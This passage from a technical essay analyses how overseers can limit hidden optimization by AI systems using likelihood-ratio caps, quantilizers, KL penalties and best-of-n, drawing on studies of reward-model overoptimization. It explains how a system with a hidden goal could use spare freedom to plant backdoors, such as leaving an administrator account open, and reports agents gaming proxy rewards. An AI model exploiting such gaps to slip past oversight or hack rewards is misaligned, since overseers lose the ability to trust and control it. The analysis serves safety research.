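Biologists have a similar problem when they ask how special a molecule is. The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure called functional information in 2003, and developed it with colleagues in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin, Carothers et al., 2007). They choose a function, such as binding to a particular molecule, and a way to measure how well each configuration performs it. They then calculate functional information like Yudkowsky's original optimization power, by counting the configurations that perform the function at least as well as the one being measured.

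One of their examples is a ten-letter message to a fire department about a house on the corner of Main and Maple Streets. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings, such as FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN, would probably bring a fire engine. Producing one of these strings therefore takes about 37 bits of selection (the published figure is 36).

Functional information does not increase just because a message gets longer. Any message that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST will bring the fire engine, so another 20 letters after that add 94 bits of surprisal but no functional information. These are leftover bits, in the terms used above, and a sender could use them to spell out anything.

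Hazen and colleagues insist that the quantity is meaningless until someone chooses the function. An RNA molecule can score high for one reaction and zero for many others. Calculating the quantity exactly also requires knowing how well every possible configuration works, which is seldom feasible. It is fairly easy to measure how well a single RNA sequence binds, but nobody can do this for all of the roughly 10^14 random sequences in some experiments. An overseer has the same difficulty estimating P(S) when successes are rare, and if the goal is hidden, the overseer doesn't know the function either.

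A high score also doesn't show where the configuration came from. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Arend et al., 2023) applies the measure to sand dunes, where the function is resistance to disturbance. The dunes that resist best are the ones that last, so they have been selected without anyone intending it.

### Dembski's specified complexity

William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, the creationist claim that living things show signs of having been designed, drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Design Inference* (1998) he proposed a procedure for explaining events, called the explanatory filter. It attributes a highly probable event to regularity, and an improbable event that fits no independently given pattern to chance. If an event is very improbable and does fit such a pattern, which Dembski calls being "specified", the filter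 attributes it to design.

His main everyday example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who decided which party came first on the ballot. Caputo said he drew lots, but the Democrats came first in 40 of 41 elections, and the judges did not believe him. A fair draw would favour the Democrats at least that heavily about once in 52 billion tries, which is nearly 36 bits.

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, agree with the verdict but say that the filter gives the wrong reason for it. Like a p-value, the filter ignores how probable the result would be if the alternative were true and Caputo had cheated. Comparing cheating with chance also requires background knowledge. They imagine an honest Caputo who spins a roulette wheel on which 00 stands for the Republicans and every other number for the Democrats. An American wheel, which has 38 numbers, would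 make the observed sequence about 34 bits more likely than a fair coin would. A cheat who favoured his own party with probability 37/38 would make it exactly as likely as the wheel does. We can rule out the wheel because nobody thinks Caputo used one, but no improbability score contains that information.

Dembski replied, in an essay published by Metanexus, that his method eliminates hypotheses instead of comparing them, and that it generalizes the rejection regions of the statistician Ronald Fisher. But Fisher's tests reject one stated hypothesis at a time, while the filter is supposed to reject every chance explanation at once. Fitelson and colleagues doubt that any general procedure could do this. Someone who rules out every explanation they can think of may still have missed some. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) defends a much narrower use of small probabilities. It requires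 a particular trial, a fixed family of probability distributions for it, and a specified event that is improbable under every one of them. If the event happens, it is reasonable to conclude that the trial followed none of those distributions.

Dembski tried to correct for patterns chosen after the fact. A later version of his measure subtracts bits for the number of patterns at least as simple as the one observed, and for the number of chances the universe has had to produce a match. For the flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with, he put these numbers at no more than 10^20 and 10^120, a deduction of about 465 bits. He, Winston Ewert and Robert Marks later defined "algorithmic specified complexity", which is surprisal minus Kolmogorov complexity given some background context. *On The Improbability of Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2013) showed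 that high values are improbable. A critical blog post, *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014), called the paper's argument atrocious, but its author found a proof and later noticed that the theorem follows from a very simple fact about probability. The theorem is essentially the bound for randomness deficiency.

The bound is sound, and Dembski is right to call specified complexity "a bona fide information measure", but he applies it to the wrong distribution. His calculation for the flagellum assumed that its parts came together at random, because he had already used his filter to set natural processes aside. Biologists think that variation and natural selection built flagella up over many generations, so a tiny probability of random assembly counts against an explanation they do not hold.

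Devine would replace Dembski's measure with randomness deficiency, but does not think that a high deficiency is by itself evidence of a designer. His example is lodestone, a naturally magnetic mineral. When it is magnetized, the spins of its iron atoms line up, which is like tossing about 10^23 heads in a row. The randomness deficiency relative to fair coins is enormous, but the cause is ordinary physics. Devine therefore recommends rejecting chance first and only then comparing natural causes with design.

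An overseer who scores an AI system's output against a weak reference could easily repeat Dembski's mistake, with the reference in place of random assembly. A high score is good evidence that the output did not come from the reference, but the overseer already knew that it came from the capable system. The overseer still has to find out whether that system was pursuing only the task or something else as well. Even a system with no other goal will have habits from its training, which might include laying out every migration plan in the same order or always naming variables in the same style. Such habits can produce a high score without a hidden goal, because the reference would almost never match those patterns. To accuse the system of a hidden goal, the overseer would have to show that the goal predicts the output better than the habits do.

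## What a cap on the likelihood ratio guarantees

An overseer who can't tell whether a system has a hidden goal or a habit can still limit the harm from either by forbidding the system to return any output much more often than the reference does. If harmful outputs are very rare under the reference, they will then be fairly rare under the system. The overseer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful or why the system might favour them.

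The argument has three premises:

1. The reference rarely causes harm. If C(x) is the expected cost of output x, the average of C over the reference's outputs is a small number ε.
2. The system obeys a ratio cap of b bits, so Q(x) is at most 2^b × P(x) for every output x.
3. No output has a negative cost.

The system's expected cost is therefore at most 2^b × ε. This cost is the sum of Q(x) × C(x) over all outputs. By the second and third premises, each term is at most 2^b × P(x) × C(x), and these bounds add up to 2^b × ε. The third premise is necessary because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

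If a disaster has a loss of 1 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the probability of a disaster. Suppose the reference causes a disaster in one of every million outputs. A cap of 10 bits then limits the system's probability of disaster to about one in a thousand. At 15 bits the limit is about 3%, and at 20 bits it is about 105%, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

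A system can reach these limits. To make a disaster as likely as possible under a cap of 10 bits, it can return each disastrous output 1,024 times as often as the reference does, and return harmless outputs slightly less often to compensate. So no proof could improve the bound without further assumptions.

The cap also limits how often the system succeeds. In the hospital example, working plans make up 1/16 of the reference's proposals, so under a cap of 3 bits even an honest system fails at least half the time. Plans that leave the old administrator account open make up 4/1,024, so a cap of 8 bits lets the system return one every time. At 6 bits it can do so at most a quarter of the time, and at 4 bits at most one time in 16. The hospital therefore needs a cap of at least 4 bits to allow reliable work and less than 8 to give any protection. If harmful plans were as common as working ones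 under the reference, no cap could do both.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses the same inequality to limit the copying of copyrighted work. Its reference is a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. If another model's likelihood ratio to the safe model is capped at k bits, its probability of copying the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes this bound as the appeal of the earlier paper's definition.

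A cap works well against copying because a reference model that never saw a text should reproduce it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with length. Suppose the reference model gives all close copies of a passage a total probability of 2^-600. Even a generous cap of 100 bits then keeps the probability of copying at or below 2^-500. The same cap would not limit a backdoor that the reference model puts into one program in a million.

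### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. The worry about maximizers is that the stated utility function usually leaves something out. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

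A quantilizer chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the reference's possible outputs by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the best until the outputs add up to a fraction q of the reference's probability. If the last one would take the total above q, only part of its probability counts.
3. It picks one of these outputs at random, in proportion to the reference's probabilities.

Every output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely, except the lowest-ranked one, which may gain less. All other outputs get probability zero. The quantilizer therefore has a ratio cap of log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for the top 10% and 6.6 bits for the top 1%. By the theorem, its expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. At q = 1 it matches the reference, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the outputs the reference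 can produce. In the hospital example, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 chooses at random among the 64 working plans.

One can approximate this without listing all the outputs by drawing 1,000 proposals from the reference, ranking them and picking one of the best 100 at random.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets more expected utility under the same cap. The probabilities must sum to 1, and no output may receive more than 1/q times its reference probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility by giving the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until none is left. Any other distribution gives probability to a worse output while a better one is still below its limit, so shifting some probability to the better one would raise the average. For example, if four plans are equally likely under the reference generator and worth 10, 8, 3 and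 1, a cap of 1 bit limits each plan's probability to 1/2. The quantilizer gives the first two plans 1/2 each, for an average of 9. Moving half of the second plan's share to the third would lower the average to 7.75.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) completes the argument by explaining why the highest ratio is the right thing to limit when the costs are unknown. Suppose an agent returns one output t times as often as the reference does. If all the cost falls on that output, the agent's expected cost is t times the reference's. An agent with a high ratio on any output is exposed to this case, however closely it follows the reference elsewhere. Together, the two results mean that a quantilizer gets the most utility for a given guarantee against unknown costs.

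*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But it also warns that lowering the fraction q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

For example, suppose the one-in-a-million disastrous outputs also have the highest stated utility, as might happen if the most profitable trades are those that can crash the market. At q = 1/1,000, an average of one choice in 1,000 is a disaster. A trial of 500 choices would have about a 61% chance of showing no disasters, but lowering q to 1/1,000,000 would then make every choice a disaster.

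An agent that accepts any option above some threshold may clear it by building a maximizer. MIRI's announcement argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if building one is very unusual under the reference. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points are compatible with the theorem, because the cap limits the chance of building a maximizer only to 2^b times the reference's chance. This limit is reassuring only if the reference seldom builds one.

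### When the proxy reward misses something good

Carey extends the analysis to cases where the third premise fails. He splits an action's true value into the proxy reward the designer wrote down and an unseen part the designer left out. The reference is a set of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that the unseen part averages at least −k over them. The demonstrators may therefore do some damage that the proxy reward misses, but no more than k on average.

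If the unseen part is never positive, the ratio-cap theorem applies directly, and the quantilizer's true value is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. Suppose k is 1, and the proxy reward averages 10 over all the demonstrations, 13 over the best half and 15 over the best tenth. Copying the demonstrations guarantees 10 − 1 = 9. Sampling from the best half guarantees 13 − 2 = 11. Sampling from the best tenth guarantees 15 − 10 = 5, which is worse than copying the demonstrations.

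If the unseen part can be positive but is always at most c, we can apply the theorem to its shortfall from c, which is never negative. This shortfall averages at most c + k over the demonstrations, so it averages at most (c + k)/q for the quantilizer. The guarantee therefore falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 1, sampling from the best half now guarantees 10, which still beats imitation, but with c = 3 it guarantees only 8.

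The guarantee fails if unseen value has no upper limit. Suppose one engineer in 100 notices a failing backup while planning a migration and repairs it, which is worth 99 units that the proxy reward omits. The other 99 engineers each do 1 unit of unseen damage. These unseen effects average zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. If the careful engineer's plan falls outside the best half by proxy reward, a quantilizer that samples from that half does 1 unit of damage every time. Multiplying all the unseen values by a million would leave their average at zero but raise the quantilizer's damage to a million units.

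Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under each assumption:

| What the proxy reward may have missed | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, benefits up to a limit | A quantilizer, for a suitable q |
| Losses up to a limit, benefits of any size | Imitation or plain optimization, whichever guarantees more |
| Losses and benefits of any size | Imitation |

In the second row, an optimizer is guaranteed the highest available proxy reward minus the largest possible loss. Carey shows that any other strategy amounts to imitating part of the time and avoiding some neglected output the rest of the time. All the unseen benefits might belong to that neglected output, while everything the strategy does instead incurs the largest possible loss. The strategy's guarantee is therefore at most a weighted average of the guarantees for imitation and optimization, so it can't exceed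 the higher of the two.

In the third row, any departure from the demonstrations makes some output more common and another less common. If the first output has an enormous unseen loss and the second an equally enormous benefit, the demonstrations still look fine on average, but there is no limit to how much the agent may lose.

These problems arise when the overseer wants a guarantee about the overall value of the system's work. An overseer who only wants to limit the probability of a disaster avoids them, because a probability is never negative. Actions with far-reaching effects seem to belong in the third row, where a quantilizer has no advantage over copying people. A later section covers these butterfly effects.

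### Experiments in grid worlds and simple games

Researchers have tested quantilizers mostly in very small environments. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used a grid of 25 squares in which one square displayed the maximum reward of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four goal squares were each worth 0.9, and most other squares 0.1. The quantilizer explored the grid, then chose at random among the squares whose displayed reward was above a threshold. Everitt and colleagues compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward, with the quantilizer's range over thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

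| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilizer collected about as much displayed reward and far more true reward, especially when there were more good squares. Its results varied a lot between runs because it sometimes settled on the corrupt square too.

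The single-goal case doesn't quite match the simple form of the theory. Only two squares pass any of the three thresholds, so the choice of threshold should not have mattered. A random choice between them would average about 0.45.

Everitt and colleagues also proved a bound for agents that can stay in any state they choose, in environments where high rewards are plentiful. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, a quantilizer with a suitable threshold loses at most about 6% of the possible reward in the long run. In one boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues speculated that a quantilizer could probably give up that 20% and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

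Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human players, in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards:

| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly |
| Hopper: control a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

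For each task, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the best half, quarter, tenth or hundredth. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

The reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy reward in all three tasks. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than these agents did. They did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that learned from the best hundredth was substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.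 (The paper's abstract, which reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines, is more favourable than these results.)

The pattern also doesn't match the theory, since quantilization worked best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball met the condition that the unseen part has an upper limit. This is probably because forward lean and true performance were correlated in the human runs, so ranking runs by lean also picked out the good ones. In Video Pinball, the best hundredth of 380 runs is only about four games, which is very little to learn from. A network that imitates selected runs also only approximates a quantilizer, so its behaviour isn't guaranteed to obey the ratio cap. I think these experiments are evidence that mild selection avoids some gross failures of optimization, but very weak evidence about the theorem.

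Newer tests are hard to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among the ways to limit optimization and calls for more empirical research on how much performance such methods sacrifice for safety. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against reward hacking, notes that quantilization needs a reliable distribution of returns and that it is hard to judge what counts as "good enough".

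Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, planned to test quantilization in deep reinforcement learning and possibly in small language models. The method would fix a threshold for the total reward and sample from the reference's runs that reach it. An existing learning algorithm could approximate this if the designer smoothly capped the reward at the threshold, so that the agent gained almost nothing by exceeding it. But because the agent controls its actions and not chance events, its runs may not follow the intended distribution, and it may take too many risks or too few. The project does not seem to have published results.

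### Enforcing a cap without knowing Q

The second premise concerns Q, which the overseer usually doesn't know. The overseer can get around this by filtering individual outputs. An output's surprisal is the highest log-ratio that any Q can give it, so accepting only outputs with a surprisal below s bits caps the log-ratio at s bits, whatever the system's goal.

This works when there are only a few options. Suppose a doctor asks which of a few standard drugs to try first, and the reference's suggestions lead to a disaster once in a million cases. With s = 5, any suggestion that passes leads to a disaster with probability below 1 in 31,250. If each output instead either always causes a disaster or never does, the filter excludes all the disastrous ones, because their combined reference probability is one in a million and an output needs a probability above 1/32 to pass.

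The filter is useless for long texts. An ordinary 200-token reply has about 600 bits of surprisal, so s must be above 600 for the filter to accept such replies. The resulting bound on harm is more than 2^600 times the reference's harm. Setting s to 10 would give a meaningful cap, but the filter would then reject practically every reply of normal length.

The overseer can keep the cap small even for long texts by having the reference write n drafts and letting the capable system only pick one. The system can return a text x only if x is among the drafts, which has probability at most n × P(x). The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, or log₂ n bits, however long the drafts are and whatever the system prefers. With 1,024 drafts, the cap is 10 bits. This assumes that the system can't influence the drafts. The system also can't contribute anything the reference wouldn't have written, so if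 the reference succeeds at a task once in a billion tries, the system needs about a billion drafts to choose from.

Letting the capable system write the output and rewarding it for staying close to the reference does not provide the guarantee that quantilization does. Suppose the agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the logarithm of P(x), where λ sets how much closeness counts. One output has the highest combined score (barring ties), and the agent returns it every time. Q(x) is then 1 for that output, so the likelihood ratio is 1/P(x). Raising λ moves the agent to a more probable output, but the agent still returns only that one.

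In the hospital example, all 1,024 plans have the same reference probability, so the closeness term is also the same and does not affect the choice between them. Suppose the agent chooses plan 417, which has an unseen cost of 1,024 units, while the other plans have none. The expected cost is 1 unit for the reference and at most 16 for a quantilizer with q = 1/16, compared with 1,024 for the agent.

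The gap grows with the number of possible outputs. Carey points out that with a continuum of actions, each action has zero probability under the reference, so an agent that settles on one can lose any amount. The published methods he knew of in 2019 for combining reinforcement learning with imitation all used a weighted sum of the two. A penalty on the KL divergence instead applies to the whole distribution Q, which gives the agent a reason to vary its outputs.

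### How caps add up over steps

Many tasks require a series of decisions, and an overseer may cap the likelihood ratio of each one. By the chain rule, the likelihood ratio of a whole plan is the product of the ratios of its steps, so the plan's total in bits is the sum over its steps. A cap of 1 bit per step therefore allows 20 bits over 20 steps, which is enough to make certain a plan that the reference generator would produce one time in a million.

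Suppose a trading agent makes 20 decisions in a row, and at each one the reference, a model of human traders, borrows more money half the time. A quantilizer that chooses from the top half at each step, and ranks borrowing higher because it raises expected profit, borrows more every time. Each decision is common under the reference, but the reference would borrow more 20 times in a row only about once in a million runs, so its safety record contains almost no evidence about what happens after such a streak. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's announcement.

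The build-up matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If the harm from each decision depends on that decision alone, the expected harms add, so a cap of 1 bit per step limits the total expected harm to twice the reference's, however many steps there are. This limit applies to the harm from a trader mistyping individual orders, but not to the harm from debt that accumulates over many trades.

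If even one disaster would be unacceptable, the guarantee weakens as requests accumulate, even when the requests are separate. Suppose the reference generator has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disaster. A cap of 10 bits then limits the chance to at most about one in a thousand per request. Over 1,000 requests these limits add up to more than 1, so their sum no longer gives a useful bound on the chance of at least one disaster.

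The overseer can instead set one cap for the whole plan. A cap of ten bits spread evenly over 20 steps allows half a bit per step, so the agent can make its favoured action about 1.4 times as likely as the reference does. A quantilizer applied to whole plans enforces such a cap, but it can fail if the plans have too much in common. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one corrupt state displays a high reward and many routes lead to it. Most high-scoring plans then end in that state, so choosing among them at random gives little protection.

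Writing a text is also a series of steps, so a limit of 1 bit per token allows 200 bits over a 200-token reply. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) therefore sets one budget for the whole text. It keeps a strong language model that may reproduce copyrighted text close to a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. The budget applies to every prefix of the text as well as to the finished version. It is mainly a limit on KL divergence, so it restricts the average log-ratio, and the log-ratio of a single output can exceed the budget.

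## Average divergence as a budget for optimization

Developers who train language models also limit how far a system may move from a reference, but most limit the average log-ratio instead of the highest one. They usually do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward, and it contains errors because the comparisons are limited and the people making them have biases.

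To limit these errors, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence of the new model from the starting model. The starting model is the reference P, and the new model's outputs follow Q. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the new model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small.

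Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, state which Q does best on reward minus penalty:

Q(x) = P(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z,

where R(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If one output scores β more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Without the penalty, the best Q would simply return the highest-scoring output every time.

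If the reward is bounded, this ideal Q also has a ratio cap. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β equal to 1, no output can become more than e^10 times as likely, a cap of 14.4 bits. An unbounded reward gives no such cap, and real training only approximates the ideal Q. Some recent methods for training on mathematics and code leave out the penalty so the model can move further.

### What an average lets through

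A ratio cap of b bits keeps the KL divergence at or below b bits, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. But capping the divergence at b bits does not cap the ratio at b bits, because a huge ratio on outputs that the system seldom returns hardly moves the average.

If the reference again causes a disaster in one of every million outputs, a system that makes disasters 100,000 times as likely causes one in every ten outputs, and makes everything else about 10% less likely. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.1 × log₂(100,000) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9), which is about 1.5 bits, or 1.06 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Under a ratio cap of the same size, no output could become more than 2.9 times as likely, so disasters would stay below three in a million.

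Making the reference safer also does little to strengthen an average limit. If the reference caused a disaster only once in a trillion outputs, the bound from the cap would be a million times lower, but the same 1.5 bits of KL would still allow a disaster 4.5% of the time. In general, raising an event's probability from p to δ takes at least δ × log₂(1/p) − 1 bits of KL, so the permitted δ shrinks only as fast as log₂(1/p) grows.

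In the hospital example, a system needs 4 leftover bits to leave the old administrator account open every time. With 3, it can still do so 88% of the time. A ratio cap of 3 bits, measured against the reference's working plans, would limit it to 50%.

A developer can estimate the average divergence by sampling the system's outputs and averaging their log-ratios. This is a practical advantage over the highest ratio, which no sample can establish because the output with that ratio may not have appeared yet.

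### The divergence of best-of-n

The average and the maximum stay close together for best-of-n, which picks the draft with the highest proxy reward from n drafts by the reference. It is one case of the system in the previous section that could only pick among n such drafts, which had a ratio cap of log₂ n bits.

To find its KL divergence, we give each output a rank u, the reference's chance of producing something that scores no higher. We assume that scores never tie and that no single output has much probability, so the ranks of the reference's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

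1. All n drafts have ranks below u with probability u^n. The winner's rank therefore has density n × u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for the reference, so n × u^(n−1) is the likelihood ratio of an output with rank u.
2. The natural logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n−1) × log u.
3. If u is the winner's rank, u^n is itself spread evenly from 0 to 1. Minus the natural logarithm of such a number averages 1, so log u averages −1/n.
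4. The KL divergence is therefore log n − (n−1)/n nats.

With 1,024 drafts, this comes to 5.9 nats, or about 8.6 bits, while the highest log-ratio is 10 bits. The gap between the average and the maximum stays below 1.5 bits however large n is, which makes best-of-n much safer than its average alone implies. The 10-bit maximum means that any outcome becomes at most 1,024 times as likely, so the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most about one in a thousand. An arbitrary system with the same 8.6 bits of KL could cause that disaster 48% of the time.

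Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. In their example, the reference returns two outputs equally often. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^−n, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same draft is unlikely to turn up twice. This is usually true of long texts but not of the hospital's 1,024 plans. If the score records only whether a plan works and ties are broken at random, best-of-1,024 on those plans has a divergence of 4 bits, less than half the formula's value.

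### Overoptimization in 2022

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* used KL divergence to measure how much optimization had been done. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 nats (14 bits) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to reach the same divergence.

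Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then measured the fall systematically. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty in others.

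The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats. Two curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Back to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d × (α − γd) | d = α/(2γ) | At 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d × (α − γ log d) | d = e^(α/γ − 1) | At about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

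The constants α and γ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The last two columns follow from the formulas. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the scores well. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

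Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy and never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy that has learned to favor longer answers might reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

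Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for similar amounts of optimization and overoptimization. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

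"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without increasing the reward. All 6 of the leftover bits in the hospital's alphabetical system come from this kind of change. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

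In these experiments, the KL penalty limited how far the gold score moved, much as ending the training early would have done, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their settings. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can, which is the case that matters most to an overseer worried about hidden optimization.

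*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

### How much divergence the data can support

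*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the square root in these curves. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reference chooses without regard to reward. For any positive number t, a system with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 in average reward. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). Best-of-1,024 has a divergence of 5.9 nats, which gives a bound of 3.4σ. With a perfect scorer it gains about 3.2σ, so the bound is nearly attainable.

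This inequality does not depend on what the score measures. If scores on a hidden goal are normally distributed under the reference, a system with 6 nats of divergence can raise their average by at most about 3.5 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a proxy trained on M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of M, by about one bit for each doubling of the data, because optimizing beyond that mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes.

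They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, recording the peak gold score for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) had an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), against 0.571 for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M reached 0.990, and their statistical test could not distinguish between the two curves. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square-root curve fit better by that test. The slow growth with data is therefore better established than the exact formula.

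The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed is one of four possibilities. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold and gives an algorithm to find it. The algorithm requires measurements of the true reward, which an overseer does not have for harms that nobody can recognize.

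Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied a softer method in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. The method picks among the drafts at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be chosen. It reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimization in a model's weights, in the selection among its outputs, and in the prompt it receives. A small example in the paper shows that a larger divergence does not necessarily mean more exploitation. Three worthless outputs are equally likely under the reference, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. One system returns the first output 70% of the time and the others 15% each, a KL divergence of 0.40 bits from the reference. Another raises the second output's probability to 40% by lowering the third's, a divergence of only 0.02 bits.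 Only this second system exploits the proxy's error, because the first returns the wrongly rewarded output less often than the reference does.

A budget has to apply to behaviour, not to the number of edits a developer makes to a prompt. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. One short instruction may change the output distribution a great deal, so limiting edits does not guarantee any limit on KL.

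### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound σ√(2K) holds only if very high scores are extremely rare under the reference. To show what can happen when they are less rare, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with large losses on financial markets.

Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of one over the original probability of such rewards. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

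The table shows this for two reference distributions, with c = 10. The reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the heavy-tailed distribution and 2^−t under the light-tailed one.

| Tail | Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Rise in average reward | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
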